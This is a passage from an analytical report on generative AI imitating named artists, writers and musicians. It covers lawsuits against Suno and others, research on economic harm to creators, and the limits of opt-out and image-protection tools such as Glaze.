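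But only one person had White's job on that show, while hundreds of bands may share an instrument, a tempo and a decade. A court that accepted the broadest version of the musicians' argument would also come very close to giving them ownership of a style. Judge Alex Kozinski, who thought the court should have reconsidered *White*, warned that the decision had given celebrities control over anything that reminded the public of them.

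In early November, Suno made a related objection when it asked the judge to dismiss the case. Federal copyright law overrides state laws that give people rights equivalent to copyright. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) reports Suno's argument that Congress chose not to protect artistic style, and that letting musicians sue over it would create "a shadow state law IP regime". This argument is much stronger against Calle's claim than against one based on Buddy Guy's voice. The *Midler* court explained that copyright doesn't protect a voice, so a state can protect it without interfering with copyright law.

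Suno also made a free speech argument under the First Amendment, comparing a prompt that names an artist to a producer in a studio asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". People do use names this way, and it would be strange if the law stopped them. But the comparison only explains why the user may say the name. The producer's musicians would still have legal trouble if they sang like Isbell in a commercial.

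The two sides also disagree about how Suno handles artists' names. Suno says it doesn't let users prompt its model with them and translates them into tags, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". The musicians say that many names get through. They also argue that the translation proves their point, because Suno could not suggest styles like Taylor Swift's without recognising her name. That inference is weak, since a simple table of names and genres, kept outside the music model, could do the same. The songs that seem to reproduce a particular voice are better evidence.

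One claim against Suno depends much less on what the songs sound like. An Illinois biometric privacy law generally requires companies to get written consent before they collect someone's voiceprint. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno* quotes the musicians' definition of a voiceprint as the "unique identifying characteristics" of a voice that can identify a person. If Suno extracted such characteristics during training, it could be liable even if a filter later blocked every imitation. The musicians would have to show that a model trained on songs contains voiceprints in the law's sense, and it may not.

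Sixteen more musicians and estates, including the country group The Chicks, joined the suit on 24 November. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reports that Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion a day later in light of the new filing. Despite the headline, the denial was probably routine, because Suno's motion had attacked a complaint that the musicians had since replaced. It doesn't mean the judge rejected Suno's arguments about style or free speech. The new plaintiffs do help with a different problem, because Suno had questioned whether four people from four southern states could sue under the laws of places where they didn't live.

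The expanded suit also covers Suno's v6 model, released in September 2026. Suno says it built v6 from scratch with licensed music from partners such as Warner Music. The musicians allege that v6 still responds to their names, producing accordion-led folk-punk for Franz Nicolay and trombone salsa for Willie Colón. If that's right, licensing the training data may settle a dispute with a record company without resolving the musician's own claim. But v6 may have learned only the genres, in which case the musicians are objecting to something much more like style.

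The companies that control Elvis Presley's name, image and music sued Suno separately in California on 6 November, under the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's older publicity law and copyright law. They presented almost 50 recordings as examples. They allege that some contain a voice "readily identifiable" as Presley's, according to So (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*. They want damages, an order to stop, and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in training data. Suno replied that it doesn't allow prompts that name specific artists and uses outside companies to screen uploads, according to Henderson (2026), in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*.

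The Presley case is a narrower and probably safer use of publicity law than the Isbell suit, because it concerns one of the best-known voices in the world and the Tennessee statute explicitly covers simulated voices. Presley died in 1977, so the case shows that these rights don't always end when a creator dies. A rule that protects only living creators, like OpenAI's, would let people imitate a singer whose estate has a better legal claim than most living artists have.

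### A name on the product

The creator's name can also appear on what the user receives, which has quite different legal effects. The writing assistant Grammarly's Expert Review feature offered AI-generated editing advice under the names of real writers and academics without their consent. In March 2026 the journalist Julia Angwin sued the company behind Grammarly, Superhuman, which withdrew the feature.

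Grammarly supplied the names itself, and they made its advice look more valuable. Angwin's complaint would be just as strong if the advice read nothing like her own editing. It might even be stronger, since poor advice under her name could damage her reputation. By contrast, a user who asks a chatbot to edit a paragraph "the way Julia Angwin would" has supplied the name, probably knows she had no part in the answer, and may never show it to anyone.

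Some of Suno's alleged outputs fall between these situations. When the lawyers entered "Guy Forsyth", they got a blues song that Suno had titled "Guy Forsyth". The user typed the name, but Suno then put it on a song that other people might find online and mistake for his. Suno could avoid this fairly easily by never using a name from the prompt as a title, even if it did nothing about the sound.

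Buyers can have a claim of their own when a name misleads them. After Michael Jackson's death, a fan sued Sony over songs on the 2010 album *Michael*, alleging that an impersonator had sung them. California's Supreme Court held that Sony's statements about the singer could be grounds for a claim under consumer protection laws, according to D.C. Bar. Sony and the estate later removed the songs from streaming services and settled. Selling a generated song as a real singer's work could lead to the same kind of claim.

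US law therefore protects creators least when a user types a creator's name and gets something that shares only that creator's style, which is the situation name filters address most directly. It protects them more when a voice is recognisable as theirs, even if nobody typed a name. The table sets out the differences.

| What someone uses | What may protect the creator | Strength of protection |
|---|---|---|
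| Name in a prompt | Right of publicity, if the company profits from responding to names | Weak against a private user; undecided against the company, and at issue in the Isbell suit |
| Name on the output or product | Right of publicity; false endorsement; consumer protection law for misled buyers | Strong when the name helps to sell something; weak when it is a truthful reference, as in a review |
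| Voice | Right of publicity, including *Midler* and the ELVIS Act; false endorsement | Strong in advertising; less certain for other generated songs, and different from state to state |
| Face | Right of publicity; false endorsement; NO FAKES, if Congress passes it | Strong in advertising; weaker for news, parody and private use |
| Style alone | Possibly the wide idea of identity in *White* | Very weak; the Copyright Office recommended against including it in a new right |

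## What harm does imitation do to the creators imitated?

A model's imitations can harm a creator in four ways. Clients may use an imitation instead of paying for a commission. Buyers may mistake an imitation for the creator's own work. The creator may lose control over their name and style, even if they lose no sales. And the creator, or younger people hoping to enter the profession, may make less new work because the effort no longer seems worthwhile.

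These harms are hard to separate from the effects of generative AI in general. Suppose a games company stops hiring Greg Rutkowski. If its staff now type his name into an image generator, he has lost the job to imitation. If they type "epic fantasy dragon" and like the result, he loses just as much money, but a model that refused to imitate him would not have helped. Most research on artists' incomes can't distinguish between these cases.

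### How good are imitations of living novelists?

The most detailed experiment on imitating particular writers is in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers chose 50 well-known authors, some living, such as Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and some dead, such as Hemingway and Woolf. They paid 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of these authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the style, and a detailed outline of the passage's content.

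The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers from the US and UK. Each judge saw a human passage and an AI passage without labels and chose the better-written one. In separate comparisons, the judges saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. The researchers collected 10,920 judgments in all.

When the models had only the prompt, the MFA readers strongly preferred the human passages. The general readers had no clear preference on style and somewhat preferred the AI passages for quality.

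Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the living authors, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the test passages out of the training data, and the new passages shared little wording with the originals. Both groups of readers now preferred the AI passages on both questions.

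The table gives the paper's odds ratios and the share of choices that went to AI. An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI passage.

| Readers and question | Models with a prompt only | Models fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| MFA readers: closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| MFA readers: better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
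| General readers: better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is (p/(1 − p))², so a ratio of 8.16 means they chose it about three times in four. The paper gives the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and we can calculate them for the prompted ones with the same formula.

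Readers chose the AI passage more than half the time for 29 of the 30 authors when judging style and for 28 when judging quality. Authors who had published less were no harder to imitate. But each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, so the result for any single author depends heavily on that passage.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison understates the cost of producing a novel with a model, because somebody would still have to turn the raw text into a coherent book.

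The experiment shows that a cheap imitation of a particular living author can satisfy readers for a page or so, so poor quality is no longer an obstacle to substitution at that length. But readers judged the quality of the AI passages against other writers' imitations, not the author's own work. The experiment therefore bears most directly on whether AI can replace a hired imitator, such as a ghostwriter who continues a popular series. A reader who likes Sally Rooney may still want her next book because she wrote it.

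The experiment also didn't measure sales. Readers paid nothing, saw no prices and didn't know which passages came from a model. The researchers accept that readers might change their minds if they knew, though they suspect that a low enough price would win many of them back.

They also argue that their results count against Judge Chhabria's view, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, that famous authors have less to fear from AI books than unknown ones. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. The imitated authors were famous, but a famous author's advantage comes largely from the name on the cover, and the experiment left the names off.

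### Illustrators and copies of their own style

Clients often hire illustrators for a recognisable style. In *Copying style, Extracting value*, Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2024) studied how illustrators see imitations of their own style. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each of four professional illustrators in New York, on 30 of that illustrator's pictures, and interviewed the illustrators as they tried out the models.

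The illustrators thought the models had captured colours, textures and shading well, but only in fragments. One said that her model got some details right but "just chops them up so weirdly". She would have used one texture for grass and another for rocks, but the model blended the two. The illustrators also regarded their choice of subject as part of their style. When another illustrator asked for a zoo, which she would never draw, the result didn't look like her work.

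None of the four illustrators worried that a model would replace them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the most worried people may have stayed out of the study. The researchers had approached seven illustrators, and two of those who refused felt it would be too confronting to see a machine easily reproduce their life's work. The study also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is an old model.

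More importantly, the client decides whether an imitation is good enough. The four illustrators were hard on imitations of their own work, as were the artists in the experiment by Dinu and colleagues, but the illustrators were kinder to imitations of each other's. If even a fellow illustrator overlooks some faults, an art director with a small budget may not notice them or may not care. Porquet and colleagues point out that long before image generators existed, design studios saved money by having their own staff imitate freelancers' styles.

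Artists were much more concerned in an earlier survey, reported in *Glaze* (2023), a paper about a tool for blocking style mimicry. In that survey, 77% of artists thought a model had imitated other artists' styles successfully or very successfully, 97% expected mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, and 78% expected it to affect their own. Unlike most of the market research, these answers concern imitation of particular artists, but those about job security are predictions by people with good reason to be afraid and don't show how many commissions artists lost.

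### What happened to sales and commissions?

Market studies come closer to measuring artists' incomes, but they measure the effects of generative AI as a whole. The better ones compare the change in a market exposed to AI with the change over the same period in a similar market that AI barely affected. If both markets would have changed by the same amount without AI, the difference between their changes is the effect of AI.

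Goldberg and Lam (2025) used this method in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* to study a large platform for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses license for articles and advertisements. The platform announced in December 2022 that it would admit AI images, and did so about six months later. For legal reasons it kept AI images out of searches for brand names, so those searches could serve as the comparison group.

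After the AI images arrived, the number of new images more than doubled, while production of non-AI images fell by about 20%. The number of artists producing them in a given month fell by about 22%. Total sales rose by about 48% (the paper's figure of 39% is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale), but sales of non-AI images fell by nearly a third. The platform sets the same price for every image, so artists couldn't make up for lost sales by charging more.

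The market grew, but artists who didn't use AI earned less from it. The study is good evidence that AI images in general replace human-made ones, but it doesn't show whether anyone typed an artist's name to make them. Buyers who want a picture of, say, a woman at a petrol pump rarely care whose style it is in.

Research on freelance platforms also suggests that AI has reduced demand. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Demirci and colleagues in which job postings for image creation fell by 17% relative to postings for more manual work. It also cites Hui and colleagues, who found that image generators reduced employment and earnings among freelancers in artistic professions, including highly rated freelancers. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the same literature, adds that the effects on high-quality workers were not always statistically significant.

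Interviews help explain the fall in demand. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 16 of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers said that AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for human work, and 13 of those 16 used it themselves. A graphic designer said that AI could make a logo in 15 minutes, a job that used to take three to five days. Clients can get a cheap logo without imitating a living designer, so a rule against requests for a named creator's style would do little for these freelancers.

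### A market where commissions increased

The best evidence against the idea that AI simply takes work from artists comes from China. In October 2022, hackers leaked NovelAI's image model, which specialised in anime. People in China, who had little access to foreign image generators, could then make anime pictures for almost nothing. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) examined 197,068 orders placed from January 2022 to February 2023 on Mihuashi, a site where customers commission artists. They compared orders for full-body drawings of anime characters, which the leaked model could produce, with orders for wallpaper images, which they thought it could not produce well.

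The paper reports that the average price of character drawings fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%. These percentages can't all be right, because 2.21 times as many orders at 36% of the old price would bring in less money than before. The paper treats logarithmic coefficients as percentages. Converted correctly, the coefficients mean that prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 76%.

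Most of the growth came from cheap orders for personal use, which suggests that many of the new customers could not have afforded a drawing before. Commercial orders stayed relatively stable. Artists who had joined before the leak won 97% of completed orders, so newcomers with AI tools had not replaced them.

This is encouraging for artists, but they had to complete far more drawings at about half the price, so they gained only if they could also work much faster. The study also compares one category of picture with only one other, so anything else that changed demand for either would look like an effect of AI. It ends less than five months after the leak, and customers who were still paying artists in early 2023 may have needed less help once the models improved. Like the stock-image study, it measures the effect of cheap AI pictures, not of imitating particular artists.

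### Do artists make less new work?

NovelAI's generator also affected Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists share anime and manga pictures. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares about 675,000 established illustrators with about 60,000 established comic artists on the site. The generator was bad at keeping a character looking the same from panel to panel, as comics require. Shortly after its launch, AI pictures made up about 22% of new illustration posts but only 4% of new comic posts.

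Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The fall was 14.3% for illustrators who mostly linked their posts to commercial sites, such as those selling subscriptions, and 9.4% for the rest. Viewers also bookmarked illustrations less often, which matters financially because illustrators on Pixiv use attention to attract subscribers and paid requests.

The fall in uploads could reflect either fear of AI or actual competition from it. Competition seems to explain at least part of it, because uploads fell more among artists who drew franchises, such as Pokémon, that had attracted more AI pictures. Artists in the most exposed groups also used fewer of the tags common on AI pictures and spread their work over more franchises. Some of the measured fall may therefore come from artists who changed their plans and still draw a great deal elsewhere.

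The fall in uploads is the strongest evidence that AI discourages new work, but it is not evidence about the effect of imitating named artists. Kim and colleagues measured how many AI pictures each franchise attracted, not how often users asked for each artist. Most of the illustrations were also fan art, so the artists who lost attention to AI were often using other people's characters themselves.

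Artists themselves attribute harm more directly to imitation. In the *Glaze* survey, 88% of artists expected mimicry to discourage new students from studying art. One wrote that AI art had put them off uploading more work and made them think about "all the years I spent learning art". This harm would be easy to miss in sales figures because they don't include students who give up.

### Tony Justice's account

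Tony Justice is a truck driver and country musician who releases his own albums of songs about trucking. In June 2025 he sued Suno on behalf of independent musicians, and he is also involved in a similar case against Udio. According to Complete Music Update (2025), he says in his complaint that he spent years developing a distinctive image, musical style and "lyrical form", that he created the genre of "trucker music", and that one of his tracks has more than 8 million streams on Spotify. Hight (2026) writes in *After fighting for independent music careers, they face another obstacle* that he needed nearly two decades to build his audience, while AI apps can quickly produce songs that sound just like his.

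Justice himself describes the harm more broadly in Overdrive's *Tony Justice leads independent artists in AI copyright fight* (2026), saying that AI songs are "flooding the music distributors and creating tons of competition". He says he isn't "fundamentally against AI", because many musicians who can't afford to record demos could use it to make them cheaply. But he says that AI "didn't know how to write a song just by itself".

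This testimony comes from a plaintiff in a lawsuit, and the lawyers approached him to lead it. Overdrive gives no figures for his income before and after Suno appeared. His account also combines two complaints. One is about the sheer number of AI songs, which would hurt him even if none of them sounded like him. The other is the lawsuit's allegation that Suno generated soundalikes based on his songs and those of the other plaintiffs.

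The two complaints may be harder to separate for Justice than for a pop star. If one singer is closely identified with a small genre, such as trucking songs, a request for a song in that genre could produce something close to his work without naming him. Small markets may also be more vulnerable. Goldberg and Lam found that AI took over almost all new production in some niche categories of stock images. We don't know whether the same happens in music, but the finding suggests that a niche doesn't necessarily protect an artist.

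The American Dollar, an instrumental duo, alleges in its own suit that Suno helped cause a drop of nearly 80% in its licensing revenue, the music news site Radio Facts reports. But licensing income can fall for many reasons. A film-maker who wants atmospheric background music can also ask an AI music generator for it by mood, so the claim is more about competition from AI music than about imitation by name.

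### Confusion and loss of control

Confusion about who made a work depends mostly on how people label it, as with the pictures Rutkowski found under his name. But better imitations make false labels harder to catch. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so a bookseller could not rely on it to screen out novels falsely sold under a living author's name. None of the market studies counts works sold under the wrong name, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

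Imitation can also leave out the creator's name. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a fantasy novelist who published a book that accidentally included an AI prompt asking for another writer's style. Readers had no reason to think the other writer had written the book, but without the mistake they would have had no way of knowing whose style it borrowed.

Creators can lose control even when they lose no sales and no buyer is misled. In their complaint against Suno, Jason Isbell and other musicians treat a musician's identity as property that the company used without consent, according to ArtistDirect's *Jason Isbell Leads Class-Action Lawsuit Against AI Music Generator Suno* (2026). Kim and colleagues quote Megumi Ishitani, a director of the anime series *One Piece*, who objected to the Ghibli trend partly because it "treats Ghibli so cheaply", an objection that higher ticket sales for Ghibli's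 films would not have answered.

Loss of control is the harm most closely tied to named imitation, since a flood of anonymous AI pictures doesn't use anybody's name. It also needs less proof than the other harms, because an artist who sincerely objects to people generating pictures in their style has lost some control whether or not their income changes. It is harder to decide how much that loss should count against the interests of users, because artists have never had complete control over human imitators either.

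### Can imitation help the person imitated?

Being imitated may bring an artist publicity. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (2024), a study of the prompts people give to image generators, suggests that imitation could make an artist more prominent, since people tend to prefer familiar art. This may be true of some artists, but the study doesn't show that any of them gained sales. The most popular name in its 2023 Midjourney data was the film director Wes Anderson, who was famous long before image generators. A less famous artist gains publicity only if viewers learn the artist's name, and they won't learn it from a picture posted without its prompt. Rutkowski initially hoped that imitation would bring him new audiences, but soon saw it as a threat to his career.

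A Nashville musician quoted in NewsChannel 5's *Nashville musicians fight back as AI music generators face lawsuit* hopes that authenticity will be worth more because it has become so easy to simulate. This seems plausible for performers whose fans come to see them in person, but less so for people who sell background music or stock pictures to customers who never learn their names.

An imitation may also not be good enough to compete with the original. In August 2024, Reuters asked Udio for "an Americana song in the style of Tift Merritt", a Grammy-nominated singer, and got a ballad about driving old backroads. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Music Sparks Copyright Battle in Music Industry* (2024) quotes Merritt as saying "It doesn't make the cut for any album of mine." Like the New York illustrators, though, she was judging an imitation of her own work and may not have been impartial.

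Artists can also benefit by using the tools themselves. *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) found that text-to-image AI made artists considerably more productive, and that their peers might rate the resulting work more favourably. But these gains go to whoever adopts AI, and that may not be the person whose style it imitates. On Pixiv, fewer than 0.5% of established artists switched to posting mainly AI pictures, and newcomers posted most of the AI work.

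The most convincing argument against large losses is that many users would never have commissioned anything. Someone who generates a wizard for a weekend game of Dungeons & Dragons wasn't going to pay Rutkowski for a painting, so the 93,000 prompts that used his name in 2022 represent far fewer than 93,000 lost sales. But a few lost commissions from games publishers could cost him more than thousands of hobbyists' pictures, and a count of prompts doesn't show whether that happened.

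### What would show that named requests cost a creator money?

None of these studies isolates how requests for a named creator's style affect that creator's income. Some examine imitation of particular creators and others measure market activity, but none does both.

| Study | Does it examine imitation of particular creators? | What does it measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Yes, 50 authors | Readers' choices between unlabelled passages |
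| Porquet and colleagues | Yes, four illustrators | The illustrators' opinions |
| *Glaze* | Yes | Artists' opinions and predictions |
| Goldberg and Lam | No | Production and sales of stock images |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Prices, orders and revenue for commissions |
| Kim and colleagues | No, only AI pictures of each franchise | Uploads and bookmarks |
| Freelance studies by Demirci, Hui and their colleagues | No | Job postings, employment and earnings |

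To find out whether imitation reduces artists' commissions, researchers would need to know how often users name each artist and what happens to that artist's commissions. AI companies have the prompts, while artists, agents and commission sites have the payment records. A simple correlation would not be enough, because users tend to name artists who are already becoming popular. An artist's income could rise alongside the number of imitations even if the artist were losing work to them.

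A sudden change in a model would give better evidence. When Stable Diffusion 2.0 stopped responding to many artists' names in November 2022, researchers could have compared those artists' commissions with those of similar artists whose names still worked. If imitation had been reducing the first group's work, their incomes should have recovered somewhat. The effect might have been small, since people could keep using the older version. OpenAI's 2023 refusal to imitate living artists would be harder to study because it applied to them in general, so there is no obvious comparison group.

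An experiment with real buyers could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could give art directors a budget and let them commission a particular illustrator, use a generic AI picture, or buy nothing. A second group would have the same options plus a labelled AI imitation of that illustrator. If fewer people in the second group hired the illustrator, the difference would measure the commissions lost to named imitation, separate from those lost to AI pictures in general. If the imitation mainly attracted people who would otherwise have bought nothing, the illustrator would have lost little income.

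## How can a creator refuse or permit imitation, and does it work?

A creator who wants to prevent imitation has to keep their work out of a model's training data and stop the model from producing their style on request. Most tools deal only with training data. They are usually *opt-out* systems, in which a company can use the work until the creator objects, rather than *opt-in* systems, which require the creator's agreement first.

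| Where it acts | Tool | Who must act | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Notices on websites, including reservations of rights under EU law | Usually whoever runs the website | Copying by companies that obey the notice | Copies on other sites; data collected earlier or bought |
| Training | Company forms and shared registries | The creator or an agent, often one work at a time | Use of the listed works in future models | Existing models; unlisted works and copies |
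| Output | Blocks on names | The AI company, sometimes after a request | Prompts that use the name on that company's service | Descriptions, reference images and other companies' models |
| The artwork | Protective changes to the image file | The artist, before posting it | Some imitation by models trained on the altered file | Unaltered copies; models and techniques the tool wasn't built for |

### Notices on websites

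AI companies gather much of their training data with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. A website can use a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, by name, to leave particular pages alone, but crawlers can ignore the file. OpenAI says in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) that it takes these requests into account whenever it trains a new model.

Until recently, a site had to list each company's crawler separately. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a proposal for one shared instruction on AI training to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. A site adds the line `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training`, followed by "allow" or "disallow", and can make exceptions for particular material (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). Anthropic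 has begun to support the instruction, and OpenAI promises to follow "in the coming months" (*Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*). Google plans to support it in 2027, and Meta has made no commitment. The IETF has not approved the proposal.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, called the instruction "window dressing". He pointed out that the companies had not promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. An illustrator's site could therefore turn away Anthropic's crawler, and Anthropic could still get the same pictures from another source. Bannister still thought the instruction was worth having as one control among many.

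Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies obey these files. Abu-Fadel cites a count by the firm ScalePost, in which crawlers from the four supporting companies made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days. Only 0.15% of those requests were for robots.txt, but a crawler can read the file once and then fetch thousands of pages in line with it, so compliance can't be judged from this figure.

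The main problem for individual artists is that website owners control robots.txt. A painter can't edit the file on ArtStation or Instagram, and even one with a personal site can't control what fans and magazines repost elsewhere. In 2024, OpenAI called such controls "incomplete solutions" because many creators don't control the sites where their work appears.

Refusing can also make a creator harder to find. Microsoft will let sites set a separate preference for *grounding*, which means looking up web pages to answer a user's question, but it warns that blocking grounding could make a site less visible in its AI products. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google will apply the training instruction to grounding for Gemini as well. An illustrator who hopes clients will find her through a chatbot may have to choose between visibility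 and keeping her pictures out of training.

The *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025) describes how a site can also use paywalls or block particular crawlers. These measures are stronger than a request, but a paywall is a poor solution for a portfolio meant to attract clients.

### Reserving rights under EU law

In the European Union, a refusal can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. This permission does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act also requires suppliers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

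This is still an opt-out system, and it has a large gap because Article 3 of the directive gives research organisations a separate permission that rights holders can't override. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied the German version of that exception to LAION, a non-profit that had compiled the image dataset behind early versions of Stable Diffusion. A photographer had sued LAION over a picture from a stock agency's site, whose terms prohibited automated copying. The court suggested that a reservation in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since software can now interpret it, but the court didn't need to decide this.

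Large rights holders can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing directly to the companies. Sony Music and Warner Music sent opt-out letters to hundreds of AI companies and streaming services in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI’s Sora promises ‘unprecedented realism’ in AI-generated videos*. A songwriter without a publisher could send the same letters, but would first have to find out which companies to write to.

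A reservation covers the copying of works, so it doesn't forbid anyone from asking a model to imitate the creator's style. It limits imitation only if it leaves the model with too little of the creator's work to learn that style.

### Forms and registries

OpenAI offered image owners an opt-out form when it announced DALL·E 3 in September 2023. PetaPixel's *DALL-E 3 Announced, Photographers Can Opt Out of its Image Training Data* (2023) reported that the form applied only to future models. Photographers had to submit each picture they wanted excluded, along with a detailed description. At five minutes per picture, a photographer with 5,000 pictures would need more than 400 hours to opt out of one company's training. Bloomberg's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping* added that the process might not prevent imitation of an artist's style. Search Engine Journal noted that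 OpenAI also licensed datasets from other companies, so an excluded picture could still enter the training data through a stock agency the photographer had already given permission to.

A shared registry reduces the repetition. Spawning, a company co-founded by the musician Holly Herndon, let artists search LAION's dataset for their pictures and mark them as off limits. Stability AI agreed to honour these requests for Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023, Spawning counted about 80 million opted-out works. Most came through partner websites, which could opt out for all their users at once, rather than from artists who had searched for their own pictures. But the registry worked only with developers that agreed to consult it, and a registry that identifies a picture by its web address can miss copies of the picture at other addresses.

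### What became of Media Manager?

In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that seemed to solve most of these problems. Creators would use it to tell OpenAI which works they owned and whether the company could train on each one. The tool would recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources. OpenAI aimed to have it ready "by 2025" and hoped it would set a standard for the industry.

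OpenAI gave the US Copyright Office more detail that month, according to its *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024). Media Manager would identify works by how they looked or sounded rather than by removable labels in the file, so it could have found a painting that a fan had reposted without credit. OpenAI planned a worldwide launch in early 2025. It was also considering whether other AI companies could use the same preferences and whether to extend the tool to digital impersonation.

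In August 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson said its opt-out tool, Media Manager, was still in development. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reports that by January 2025 OpenAI had missed its deadline and stopped mentioning the tool. An anonymous former employee told TechCrunch, "I don't remember anyone working on it." That is only one person's recollection, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have released the tool since. Its October 2026 announcement about the shared robots.txt instruction doesn't mention Media Manager. The instruction also relies on website operators, the limitation Media Manager was supposed to overcome.

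The project was difficult. A lawyer quoted by PetaPixel pointed out that even YouTube and TikTok struggle with their systems for identifying copyrighted content. OpenAI would also have had to check who owned each work. Otherwise, anyone could have withdrawn someone else's paintings. These difficulties don't explain why OpenAI promised to launch it within months.

The promise may have been useful to OpenAI even without a product. Wolters Kluwer's *Open AI’s vison for a social contract* observes that OpenAI presented compliance with mandatory EU law as part of its mission. Ed Newton-Rex, whose organisation Fairly Trained certifies AI companies that train with consent, similarly expected that most creators would never hear of the tool, while OpenAI would use it to defend taking their work.

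### Why opting out of training may not prevent imitation

Even if Media Manager had worked perfectly and an illustrator had used it to withdraw all her pictures, future OpenAI models could still have trained on fan art in her style. Fan artists own their drawings, at least where they haven't copied hers, and their captions often name the artist who inspired them. A popular illustrator's followers could supply the couple of hundred pictures that a model seems to need, though it would presumably learn a less distinct version of her style from fan art.

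Opting out also doesn't change a model that has already learned the style. The company can retire an old model on its own service, but it can't delete the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Users can also fine-tune the style back into a newer model, as they did with Greg Rutkowski's.

A training opt-out can't prevent a model from imitating work that a user supplies. If a user uploads three of the illustrator's pictures and asks for a fourth, the model can take the style from the upload, even if it wasn't trained on the illustrator's work. It can likewise imitate a novelist's prose from several chapters that a user pastes in.

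Opting out is most likely to work for creators who have little work online and few imitators, and whose work existing models were not trained on. These creators are already hard to imitate by name, so opting out helps them by preventing later imitation. They have to do it before they are well known, when they have the least reason to think about it.

### Changing the artwork itself

Some tools are designed to make images harder for a model to learn from. Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023, makes small changes to an image before the artist posts it. The changes are meant to be barely noticeable to people but to make a model trained on the image learn a different style. Artists can use it without any AI company's cooperation. Glaze's developers reported that it disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions, and more than 85% when an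 imitator tried to counter it.

Later research found much weaker protection. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested several such tools, including Glaze, and concluded that imitators could get around all of them with little effort. They warned that the tools could give artists a false sense of security. Artists are at a disadvantage because they have to choose the protection before posting a picture, while an imitator can keep the file and wait for a better technique. Later updates to the software don't protect copies that other people have already downloaded.

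StyleProtect, the newer tool by Tang and colleagues, targets the parts of the model that respond most strongly to style. They tested it on three to five works by each of 30 well-known artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on protected and unprotected versions of the works, then compared the models' output with the originals using *style descriptors*, lists of numbers that are similar for images in similar styles. A lower similarity score means better protection.

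| Version used for fine-tuning | Style similarity to the originals | Visible change to the artwork (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.28 | 0 |
| Glaze | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Mist, another protection tool | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| StyleProtect | 0.23 | 0.26 |

StyleProtect did best, but only slightly better than no protection. On a second measure of style, where higher is better, the difference was even smaller (32.97 against 32.83). It worked much better on five cartoon styles, where similarity fell from 0.44 to 0.25. But by the paper's own measure of visible change, StyleProtect altered the pictures about four times as much as Glaze did, and many painters would dislike that.

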